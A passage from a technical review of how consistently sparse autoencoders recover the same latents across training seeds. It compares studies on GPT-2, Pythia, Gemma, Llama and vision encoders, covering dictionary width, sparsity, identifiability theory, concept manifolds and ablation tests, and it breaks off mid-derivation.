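The matching rule accounts for some of the gap. Only Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match, which can only lower the count. Their dictionaries were also wider than those in the other studies of small models, and they found that wider dictionaries overlap less. Training time has the opposite effect, since their Pythia dictionaries trained on the most tokens and more training increased the overlap. The choice between MLP output and residual stream had no consistent effect in their tests. MLP latents overlapped more than residual-stream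 latents on GPT-2 and on SmolLM, another small model, but not on Pythia. The studies differ in several of these factors at once, so it is unclear how much of the gap each one explains.

### Width, sparsity, training time and layer

The studies agree most on the effect of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between TopK dictionaries falls as *k* rises. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, where increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 80 reduced the share of stable latents from 62% to 50% and raised the share of unstable ones from 5% to 12%.

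The studies agree only in part on the effect of width, so overlap at one width is a poor guide to overlap at another. In Gemma 2 2B, increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 reduced the stable share at all three layers that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, for example from 68% to 51% at layer 18. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the unstable share instead fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionaries got wider. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, it rose from 6% at a width of 16,384 to 10% at 32,768 and 47% at 65,536.

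Longer training makes latents reappear more reliably across seeds, but seems unlikely to remove the instability entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main set-up on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more slowly, so extra training mostly helped latents that already reappeared in some runs.

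Stability also varies with depth. At the smallest width, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10 in GPT-2, and from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18 in Gemma 2 2B. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers of their model and less in the early layers and the last one.

The training objective can also affect how much the seed matters. Braun and colleagues compared three kinds of ReLU SAE on GPT-2. The standard kind is trained to reconstruct the activations, and two such SAEs with different seeds had similar latents. The second kind is trained only to leave the network's output unchanged when its reconstruction replaces the activations, and its latents differed greatly between seeds. The third kind must also reproduce the activations at later layers, and its latents were again similar across seeds. This suggests that many different dictionaries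 can preserve the network's output, and that requiring them to match intermediate activations rules most of them out.

### Are TopK or ReLU dictionaries more stable?

The studies contradict each other on which type of SAE is more consistent. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU dictionaries than between TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Gated SAEs, which use one set of weights to decide whether a latent fires and another to set its strength, also overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier work on ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute this high overlap partly to smaller widths. But the ReLU dictionaries of Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, of which about 26,000 still fired at the end, so they were not much smaller than the Pythia dictionaries with 42% overlap.

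Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU dictionaries more stable. They compare explained variance too, which matters because a dictionary could gain stability by reconstructing less. The dictionaries in the table below have 16,384 latents each and were trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of *k*.

| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
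|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, the ReLU dictionary is much more stable than the TopK one but explains 0.833 of the variance instead of 0.892. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but that doesn't account for the whole difference in stability. The ReLU dictionary with 91 active latents and the TopK dictionary with 32 reconstruct almost equally well (0.856 and 0.862), yet the ReLU dictionary's share of stable latents is 14 percentage points higher. The JumpReLU dictionary with 93 active latents matches the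 explained variance of the TopK dictionary with 80 and has about a third as many unstable latents. TopK's advantage is that it needs fewer active latents for the same quality of reconstruction.

Song and colleagues found the reverse. On Pythia 160M, PW-MCC was 0.82 for TopK, 0.74 for Gated, 0.49 for JumpReLU and 0.47 for the standard ReLU SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.79 for TopK, 0.74 for JumpReLU, 0.70 for Gated and 0.57 for the standard SAE. On their synthetic data, TopK recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE.

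One likely reason is dead latents, which never or almost never fire. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, including dead latents, and nothing pushes dead latents from different runs to point the same way. Song and colleagues report more dead latents in their standard and JumpReLU dictionaries on Pythia than in their TopK and Gated ones, and a peak at zero in the standard dictionary's distribution of cosines. They used no extra loss term to revive dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues did, and about 50 latents (0.3%) were unstable in their ReLU dictionary with 62 active latents. If dead latents stay near their random starting directions, they are unstable, so very few latents in that dictionary can have been dead.

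Dead latents would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. If the live latents in the standard Pythia dictionary matched as well as those in the TopK dictionary, with an average of 0.82, and the dead ones contributed nothing, more than 40% of the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.47.

The choice of network may also contribute to the disagreement, since the results in favour of ReLU all come from GPT-2 and those in favour of TopK come from Pythia, Gemma and synthetic data. Differences between the ReLU SAEs could contribute too. Song and colleagues let the decoder directions vary in length and multiply each latent's sparsity penalty by that length, while Gerasimov and colleagues keep every direction at length one during training. On Pythia, the standard SAE did best at the strongest sparsity penalty tried, so a stronger one might have raised its score.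 Training both types on the same network, with the same measures against dead latents, and scoring only the live latents would show whether the disagreement comes from the SAEs themselves or from how the studies trained and counted them.

### Which latents reappear

Latents that fire often are more likely to reappear. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from their TopK dictionaries on Pythia by firing rate, using the lower rate of the two latents in each pair. The mean cosine was 0.51 for pairs that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and rose with every group, reaching 0.84 for the group with the most pairs (54 to 1,200 times per million) and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent pairs. On GPT-2, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose found the same tendency at the extremes, but they also found many orphans that fire more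 often than the average latent present in all nine runs, so rarity can't be the only reason latents fail to reappear.

Latents that reappear also tend to be easier to describe. A language model writes an explanation of a latent from text that activates it, and a language model then uses the explanation to predict which other passages activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is the detection score. Paulo and Belrose found that the average score rose with the number of runs that contained the latent, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan, with a detection score of 0.865, fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other run, with a cosine of 0.10, fires on characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss understandable latents.

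The explanations of stable and unstable latents differ in content as well. Among GPT-2 latents with detection scores above 0.7, Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable latents' explanations and 32.0% of the stable latents' explanations. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given 100 labelled explanations as examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones into the two classes with 88% accuracy.

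To test how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. Going by the average rates, this overcompensates, since four unstable latents fire on 0.72% of tokens between them and one stable latent on 0.44%. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely reduced explained variance, while removing a quarter as many stable ones reduced it much more. The pattern was the same when they fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

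This is good evidence that the average unstable latent contributes little to reconstruction and prediction, but weaker evidence that unstable latents can be ignored. A latent that fires on very few tokens could matter a lot on those tokens while hardly changing an average over all text.

As a further control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, to test whether reappearance depends on what the network has learned. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, a large share of latents were stable on the trained network, while on the random network that share fell sharply and most latents were unstable. The stable latents are therefore not just a product of the SAE's design or a lenient matching threshold. Detection scores could not have shown this, because latents from the random network can also score highly, and a latent can have a convincing explanation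 even if no other run would find it.

### Should consistency be a goal?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete, universal list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is unattainable on real data, but argue that researchers are too pessimistic and should treat consistency as a standard measure of SAE quality, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They recommend routinely reporting scores such as PW-MCC, preferably broken down by firing rate.

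Their main argument is that if each run produces different latents, another team can't replicate a claim about a particular latent or circuit (a group of connected latents that carries out a task), and interpreting the dictionary has to start again with every run. Consistency also matters when an SAE's training data are private. Outsiders can't inspect the data, but a latent that keeps appearing is less likely to be an accident of one run. Techniques such as steering, which changes a model's behaviour by changing a latent's strength, already assume that the latent is well defined.

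They also respond to the objection that interpretations can be good enough without stable latents, saying that this is true for exploration but not for claims about causes or safety. They answer the worry that stability of individual latents distracts from understanding circuits by arguing that a circuit made of unstable parts is hard to verify.

Matched latents with higher cosine similarity tend to have more similar explanations, which is evidence that consistency is meaningful. GPT-4.1 rated the similarity of each pair's explanations on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 1.7 for pairs with cosines below 0.12 and 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the trend holds across all five groups.

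Choosing *k* for consistency alone can, however, worsen reconstruction. On GPT-2, it would favour the TopK dictionary with 32 active latents, which has the highest stable share of the four tested but the lowest explained variance. On Pythia, Song and colleagues got their best TopK score at *k* = 20, the lowest value they tried, so an even lower *k* might have scored higher. On Gemma, the best value was 80, and both 20 and 40 scored lower, which fits their view that too few active latents also make dictionaries less consistent. PW-MCC is thus at most one consideration in choosing *k*, and a score is hard to interpret without the explained variance of the dictionaries.

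## Why do some latents have no counterpart in another run?

Whether consistency is a reasonable goal depends on why latents fail to reappear. A better method could fix the mismatch if it is an accident of training, but two runs may never agree if there are several equally good ways to divide up the same part of the activations. A theorem from dictionary learning, the older field that SAEs draw on, gives conditions under which two dictionaries must agree. Real SAEs break these conditions in several ways, each of which could cause disagreement.

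### When two dictionaries must agree

Song and colleagues start from a requirement called the spark condition. Let the columns of $A$ be a dictionary's decoder directions, and call a code $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. The dictionary satisfies the condition at $k$ if two different $k$-sparse codes never produce the same activation:

$$A f = A f' \implies f = f' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } f, f'$$

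The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set that has a weighted sum equal to zero with weights that are not all zero. The condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$. If two different $k$-sparse codes gave the same activation, their difference would give a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero.

The coloured shapes show how the condition can fail. In the dictionary with one latent per colour-shape pair, "blue square" plus "red circle" equals "blue circle" plus "red square". These four directions are linearly dependent and no smaller set in the dictionary is, so the spark is 4. Codes are therefore unique when one latent is active at a time, but not when two are. The dictionary with one latent for each of the six properties has perpendicular directions, so its codes are always unique.

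Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about two dictionaries of the same width $n$ that both satisfy the spark condition. For a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes, if both dictionaries exactly reproduce the activations generated from that set, each using $k$-sparse codes, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. Reordering and rescaling the latents then translates perfectly between them. Without strong assumptions like these, many combinations of dictionary and codes can give the same reconstruction, even when the data contain no noise, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out.

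Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE pushes it towards these conditions. Its codes are $k$-sparse by design, and training reduces the reconstruction error. The spark condition follows if decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code. If this held but the spark were $2k$ or less, some sum of at most $2k$ directions with nonzero weights would be zero. Splitting its terms into two halves and negating one would give two different $k$-sparse codes for the same activation. The encoder returns only one code per activation, so it couldn't return both, which contradicts the assumption.

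An SAE has this property if it reconstructs its training data perfectly and if every possible $k$-sparse code is the encoding of some training activation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that real data can only approximate the second requirement. No finite dataset can meet it exactly, because there are infinitely many such codes.

In their synthetic test, TopK recovered the true directions far better than the standard ReLU SAE (0.97 against 0.63), but the data fit the theory closely. Each of the 50,000 activations was an exact sum of three out of 16 directions in 8 dimensions, and the SAEs had the correct width and, for TopK, the correct $k$. The ReLU SAE's score is close to chance in such a small space, because a random direction's best absolute cosine with 16 other random directions is typically about 0.68, and one-to-one pairing lowers the average somewhat. The theorem assumes 940,800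 codes for these sizes, so TopK succeeded with about a twentieth of the data that the guarantee requires.

### Too many latents or too few

Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so a dictionary's width will rarely equal the true number. Song and colleagues simulated dictionaries that were too narrow and too wide, using TopK SAEs and eight active directions per activation. The table shows the average cosine with the true directions and between runs.

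| True directions | Latents | Match to the true directions | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents, the SAEs found nearly all of the true directions, but their latents matched less well between runs. Song and colleagues attribute this to "selection ambiguity", where several latents are good matches for the same true direction and different runs learn different ones. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring, because the score against the true directions counts only the 80 latents in the best pairing, while the score between runs averages over all 160. If 80 of the latents matched between runs at 0.95, the other 80 would average about 0.59.

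With 80 latents for 800 true directions, an SAE can't represent them all, and each run learns a different approximation. Here too the scores are not far above chance. In a version with 20-dimensional activations, the match to the true directions was about 0.74, while a random direction's best absolute cosine with 800 others is typically about 0.67. The match between runs rose slightly, from 0.621 to 0.665, when the true directions were divided into 100 groups instead of one and each activation used directions from only one group.

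Real features also differ greatly in frequency. In natural text, a few words are very common and most are rare, and features probably follow a similar pattern. When Song and colleagues assigned frequencies of this kind to ten groups of true directions, the number of latents per group grew roughly as the group's probability to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common as another got about 2.6 times as many latents. The same dictionary can therefore have more latents than it needs for common concepts and too few for rare ones.

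In a larger simulation, with 400,000 true directions and 1,000 latents, pairs of latents that fired more often were more similar between runs, as on Pythia 160M. This suggests that the pattern arises because there are too few latents for all the rare features, and the seed influences which ones get a latent. The relationship was weak with 80 or 160 latents, which are enough for only the most common groups.

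### How real dictionaries break the conditions

Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues explain about 89% of the variance in their main set-up, and two dictionaries can differ in which 11% they miss. Training runs may also stop at different local optima, the explanation Paulo and Belrose favour.

The training data also fall short of what the theorem assumes. For a width of 16,384 and $k = 64$, it assumes a number of codes with 363 digits, while Gerasimov and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens. That many codes are sufficient but may not be necessary, and the synthetic test succeeded with far fewer, so the shortfall alone proves little. Which combinations of features occur in the data matters more. In the coloured-shapes example, an activation with two colours and no shape would distinguish the dictionary of properties from the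 dictionary of pairs, but no object produces one.

The theorem also allows negative strengths. The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps the $k$ largest values by magnitude, along with their signs, whereas most SAEs allow only positive strengths. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to uniqueness. With only positive strengths, a feature that can point either way along a line needs two latents with opposite directions. These directions are linearly dependent, so the dictionary's spark is 2 and the theorem doesn't apply for any $k$.

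Directions spread out at random easily satisfy the spark condition, which requires a spark above 128 when $k = 64$. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, any 768 random directions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the spark is 769. The condition fails when a network packs many features into a small subspace. Any $r + 1$ directions in an $r$-dimensional subspace are linearly dependent, so having more than $r$ latents in a subspace of $r \le 127$ dimensions is enough to break it. Two explanations of instability build on this kind of crowding.

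### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether the unstable latents in different runs occupy the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differ. They first measured how many dimensions the decoder directions fill, using the effective rank:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

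The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions, which measure how strongly the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. If they extend equally along $r$ axes and not at all along the others, the effective rank is $r$. For sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 (0.59 to 0.65 of the 768 dimensions, depending on the cut-off), and stable latents had one of about 620 (0.80 to 0.81).

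They then tested whether runs with different seeds share this region. They took the main axes of one run's unstable directions and calculated how much of another run's unstable directions lies in the space those axes span. On average over pairs of the 96 runs, the first run's axes captured nearly as much as the second run's own axes did.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable latents it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, levelled off at 0.67 to 0.73 and was about the same on another run. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2, so unstable latents lie in a different part of the space from stable ones, and that part is similar across runs.

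This is good evidence that the missing latents are not random noise. But a region of 450 to 500 dimensions is more than half of the space, so two runs could share it and still learn very different directions inside it.

To test whether crowding could produce this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane (a rank-2 subspace). They generated each activation by adding eight features, then trained TopK SAEs with several seeds. The 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions much less well, but the subspaces learned for them were clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance. Other ranks and sparsity levels gave the same qualitative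 result. The spark condition explains the difference between the two groups. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, while the condition requires more than 16 for $k = 8$.

However, rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low reappearance rate. The usual matching threshold is a cosine of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If a run had four evenly spaced latents in the plane, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of one of them and would count as matched. If that threshold applies here, a rate of 0.25 means that many of these latents must bunch together or point partly out of the plane. The learned dictionaries seem to mix the crowded features with others as well as rotate them.

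The true directions in the plane can be partly recovered from the activations even though the SAEs miss them. Gerasimov and colleagues selected examples with exactly one active unstable latent and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents, which should leave a remainder close to one of the true features in the plane. They clustered these remainders and used the cluster centres as new decoder directions, which substantially improved the match to the true features. This relied on knowing how many features were in the plane, which nobody knows for a real network. Freezing the new directions and retraining the encoder did not improve explained variance, so training an SAE for better reconstruction does not push it towards them.

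Gerasimov and colleagues caution that although low-rank structure is enough to make latents unstable in the synthetic model, not every unstable latent in a real language model may arise this way. Too little capacity could also produce latents with no counterpart. The effect of width differs between networks, as the previous section described, which we would expect if some dictionaries have too few latents and others have too many.

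### Curved concepts

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) look at a more specific kind of crowding. Many concepts, such as days of the week, temperatures and years, take a range of values, which a network may represent as points along a curve or surface, called a manifold. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found that activations for the days form a circle and those for years form a helix. Moving an activation step by step from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the network uses the shape.

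A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to span it. But SAE strengths can't be negative, so two latents reach only the points in the wedge between their directions. They can cover the circle only if the SAE's constant vector shifts it into that wedge. Without a shift, covering the circle takes at least three latents, with directions that surround its centre.

There are many equally good ways to choose these three. Suppose dictionary A has directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, all of length one. With the best possible codes, both reconstruct every point on the circle perfectly using at most two latents at a time, though a real encoder would only approximate these codes. But every direction in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in B, a cosine of 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.7 all six latents are orphans.

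A's latents can still be translated into B's. Two unit vectors 120 degrees apart add up to a unit vector halfway between them, so each latent in A equals the sum of its two neighbours in B. For example, A represents the unit vector at 60 degrees with its latents at 0 and 120 degrees, each at strength 1. Replacing each of these with its two neighbours gives strengths of 1, 2 and 1 on B's latents at 300, 60 and 180 degrees.

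These add up to the correct point, but B encodes that point with a strength of 1 on its latent at 60 degrees and 0 on the others. Translating one latent at a time preserves the activation but not the code. To get B's code, we have to add the contributions of all of A's latents for the circle and encode the sum with B's latents as a group.

### Capture and tiling

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold and can reconstruct every point on it. In tiling, different latents cover different parts of the manifold. Tiling has two forms. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and rarely fires with the others. In dilution, many latents with overlapping ranges fire at each point, so no small group represents the whole manifold.

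They prove that compact capture occurs under conditions similar to those of the uniqueness theorem. The conditions are that some $k$ latents span the manifold's subspace exactly, the reconstruction error is small, and the absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, with $k = 2$, this limit is 1/3. The proof assumes an idealised procedure for finding the codes, and an SAE's single-pass encoder may not find the same ones.

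In a synthetic test with 48 manifolds, four active at a time, TopK SAEs came closest to compact capture with about four active latents and moved into dilution with more. SAEs trained on Llama also seem to be in the dilution regime. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens and measured how well the best few latents reconstructed each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents needed to span the manifold's subspace. For the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired every ten years, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

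Bhalla and colleagues suggest that latents may differ between runs because a manifold has many valid tilings, and different starting weights could lead to different ones. Their main evidence comes from comparing SAEs using optimal transport. Decoder directions aligned only weakly between SAEs, and codes on random text aligned only slightly better, but codes for points on a single manifold aligned strongly.

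This supports the idea that different dictionaries can share a shape without sharing latents, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because the SAEs differ in type, width or sparsity. Strong agreement on a manifold is also partly to be expected, because, as Bhalla and colleagues note, a dictionary that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. A more demanding test would compare SAEs that differ only in seed and check whether their orphans are the latents that tile manifolds. They may not be, since many of GPT-2's unstable latents respond to fragments of words, which don't look like values of a continuous concept.

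### Translating groups of latents

When several latents share a small subspace, the natural unit to translate is the whole group, or the subspace it spans. For unstable latents, this means comparing the group's summed contribution in one dictionary with that of the corresponding group in the other. For a manifold, it means comparing the positions that the two groups assign to the same activation. Even if the groups agree, a claim about one particular latent may have no equivalent in the other dictionary, so this agreement may not be enough for one dictionary to reduce to the other.

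The groups must be found first, and decoder cosine is a poor guide. Latents that capture a manifold compactly may be nearly perpendicular, and latents that tile neighbouring stretches of it need not point in similar directions either. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by when they fire. They fit an Ising model, a statistical model that gives each pair of latents a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the activity of all the other latents. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two latents belong to the same manifold.

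Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and a simpler measure of how often two latents fire together separated the three concepts most clearly, while decoder cosine did not. They then applied the full method, without labels, to a dictionary for Llama and recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. They also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

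They describe this as a workaround rather than a solution. Under dilution, a group contains both positive and negative couplings, which makes its boundaries hard to find. They place current SAEs in this regime.

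## Do matched latents have the same effect on the network?

Researchers often test what a latent does by ablating it, which means removing its contribution from the activations. If an SAE trained from another seed has a matching latent, ablating that one should change the network in the same way. Otherwise a finding about the first latent doesn't carry over to the second dictionary, however close the match looks.

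### Same direction, different inputs

A latent's effect depends on its direction and on when it fires. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a latent's direction doesn't constrain when it fires, or vice versa, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation exactly. Two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire on the same input, while two latents with perpendicular directions can fire on exactly the same inputs with proportional activations.

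Two latents can have the same decoder direction without firing together. Suppose a network has one direction for "blue", and each of two SAEs has one latent for blue objects indoors and another for blue objects outdoors, all pointing in that direction. The indoor latent of one SAE and the outdoor latent of the other have a cosine similarity of 1 but never fire together, so decoder directions alone can't identify the correct pairing. The reverse can also happen. If smoke and fire always appear together and with equal strength, one SAE's smoke latent and the other's fire latent can have identical activity but perpendicular directions.

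Suvorikova and colleagues also derive how the two properties combine. They define the causal similarity of two latents as the cosine between the changes in the network's output when each is removed, taken over all inputs. If the later layers act like a fixed linear map $J$, removing a latent with strength $z$ and direction $d$ changes the output by $-zJd$, and

$$\text{causal similarity} = \rho \cdot \cos(Jd, Jd')$$

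where $\rho$ is the cosine between the strengths of the two latents over all inputs. The second factor is at most 1, so the causal similarity is at most $\rho$. Latents that rarely fire together can't have similar effects, whatever their directions. Latents with perpendicular directions can, if $J$ maps both directions to the same vector. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is an approximation for small ablations.

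### The output test

Li measured the effects directly in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP, which turn an image into a list of vectors, mostly one per patch. Li used three settings, each a combination of encoder, layer and dictionary width. In each setting, Li trained five ReLU SAEs that differ only in seed, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired every sampled latent with its Hungarian match in each of the other four SAEs, for 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting.

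For each pair, Li removed the first latent, and separately its match, on 500 images that the SAEs had not trained on. Let $\delta$ and $\delta'$ be the resulting changes in the encoder's output, over all its tokens. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with both sums over the images. A pair passes the output test if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the first effect.

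If $s$ is the causal similarity and $R$ is the size of the second effect divided by the size of the first, expanding the square gives $\epsilon = 1 + R^2 - 2Rs$. A match with no effect therefore has an error of 1, and an unrelated effect of equal size has an error of 2. The smallest error for a given $s$ is $1 - s^2$, so a pair needs a causal similarity of at least 0.866 to pass.

The test is not symmetric. If a latent's match has an effect in the same direction but half the size, the error is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes. If we start from the match instead, the other latent's effect is twice as large, so the error is 1 and the pair fails.

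### How many pairs pass

Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs pass, depending on the setting. In the table, a strong match has decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7, and every other match is weak.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| L0 | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Matched pairs | 2,560 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
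| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pass with a bound of 0.1 | 7.5% | 33.7% | 61.1% |
| Pass with a bound of 0.5 | 16.3% | 46.3% | 74.9% |

The Hungarian algorithm gives every latent a partner, so layer 6 of DINOv2 has 2,560 matched pairs. Only 512 of them (20%) meet the usual 0.7 cut-off, and only 304 of those (12% of all pairs) have nearly the same effect on the network. No pair below the cut-off has nearly the same effect in any of the three settings. The cut-off is therefore useful for ruling pairs out, but it overstates how many latents are interchangeable.

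Changing the bound changes the shares but not the order of the settings. The counts also hardly changed when Li repeated the test on 500 fresh images (316, 1,045 and 1,783 pairs passed) or on a second sample of latents from the same SAEs.

Passing seems to depend more on the latent than on the pair of SAEs. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 50 of the 640 sampled latents pass with their match in all four other SAEs. If every pair had an independent 12% chance of passing, we would expect fewer than one. These 50 latents account for 200 of the 304 passes. In the other two settings, 211 and 368 latents pass in all four. The latents that pass in all four usually reconstruct more of the activations' variance than random sets of the same size, although the advantage is weaker for the narrow DINOv2 dictionaries. This fits the earlier finding on GPT-2 that latents that reappear contribute most to reconstruction.

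Li used three controls to check that the test is hard to pass by accident:

- **Random directions.** Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values, so that only the encoder learned. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed.
- **Surrogate data.** Li trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. No pair passed for SigLIP and one of 2,560 did for layer 11 of DINOv2. Li did not train these SAEs for layer 6.
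- **Permuted matches.** Li kept the trained SAEs but gave each latent the match of another sampled latent. None of the 1,536 permuted pairs per setting passed, while 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 correctly matched pairs did.

The random-direction SAEs have more active latents than the trained ones and reconstruct less well, so they differ in more than their directions. The permuted matches avoid this problem because both latents come from ordinary SAEs, but they are a weak control, since a random pair is very unlikely to have a causal similarity of 0.866. The controls show that passing the test is evidence of a real correspondence, but the test does not explain why the other pairs fail.

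The large gap between settings is also hard to explain. Li first designed the test on a fourth setting, layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, where 41% of pairs pass. From there, moving to layer 6 lowers the share to 12%, halving the width raises it to 70%, and switching to SigLIP leaves it about the same. The effect of width agrees with Paulo and Belrose, who found lower overlap for wider dictionaries. The layer 6 dictionaries also have the highest L0 of the three main settings, at 552 of 6,144 latents, so depth may not be the only cause of their low share.

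### Replacing one latent with several

A latent could fail the test because the other SAE splits it into several latents. Suvorikova and colleagues describe an idealised case in which one latent in the first SAE corresponds to several in the second that share its direction but fire on different inputs. If two latents divide the first latent's squared strength equally, each alone gives an error of 0.5 at the SAE's own layer, but together they reproduce the first latent exactly.

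Li's greedy method, which adds up to eight latents at full strength, would find such a split. It raised the number of passing pairs by only 0, 1 and 5 in the three settings, so clean splits must be rare between SAEs of the same width. The other method, a weighted sum fitted by ridge regression, raised the total from 304 to 345 at layer 6, from 1,057 to 1,104 for SigLIP and from 1,790 to 1,852 for the narrow DINOv2 dictionaries. Neither method helped weak matches much:

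| Weak matches | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Pass with the match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass with greedy selection | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass with ridge regression | 2 | 4 | 11 |

For most weak matches (1,953 of 2,048 at layer 6), the greedy method selected no latents, because none in the second SAE brought the sum closer to the original contribution.

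The second SAE may still have the information. In the coloured-shapes example, the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries both represent every object perfectly, but replacing latents from one with latents from the other fails in both directions. Suppose all nine objects are equally common. Removing "blue square" changes only blue squares. The "blue" and "square" latents add up to the same vector on blue squares, but they also fire on four other kinds of object. Adding either one at full strength increases the total squared error, so the greedy method selects nothing. Even with the best fixed weight for each, one third, the error is 2/3. In the other direction, the best weighted sum of the nine latents for reproducing "blue" has an error of 1/2.

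This kind of replacement uses the same weights on every input, while the correct translation depends on which other latents are active. Li's result therefore shows only that few weakly matched latents are equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of latents. It doesn't test the previous section's suggestion that whole groups of latents might correspond, because each of Li's replacements starts from a single latent.

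### Predicting the effect from the SAE's own layer

The output test is slow because it runs the later layers of the network for every removal. Li's layer error, introduced earlier, makes the same comparison at the SAE's own layer. Its formula comes from the squared difference between the two latents' contributions, summed over all tokens $t$:

$$\sum_t \lVert z'_t d' - z_t d \rVert^2 = \sum_t z_t^2 + \sum_t z_t'^2 - 2c\sum_t z_t z'_t$$

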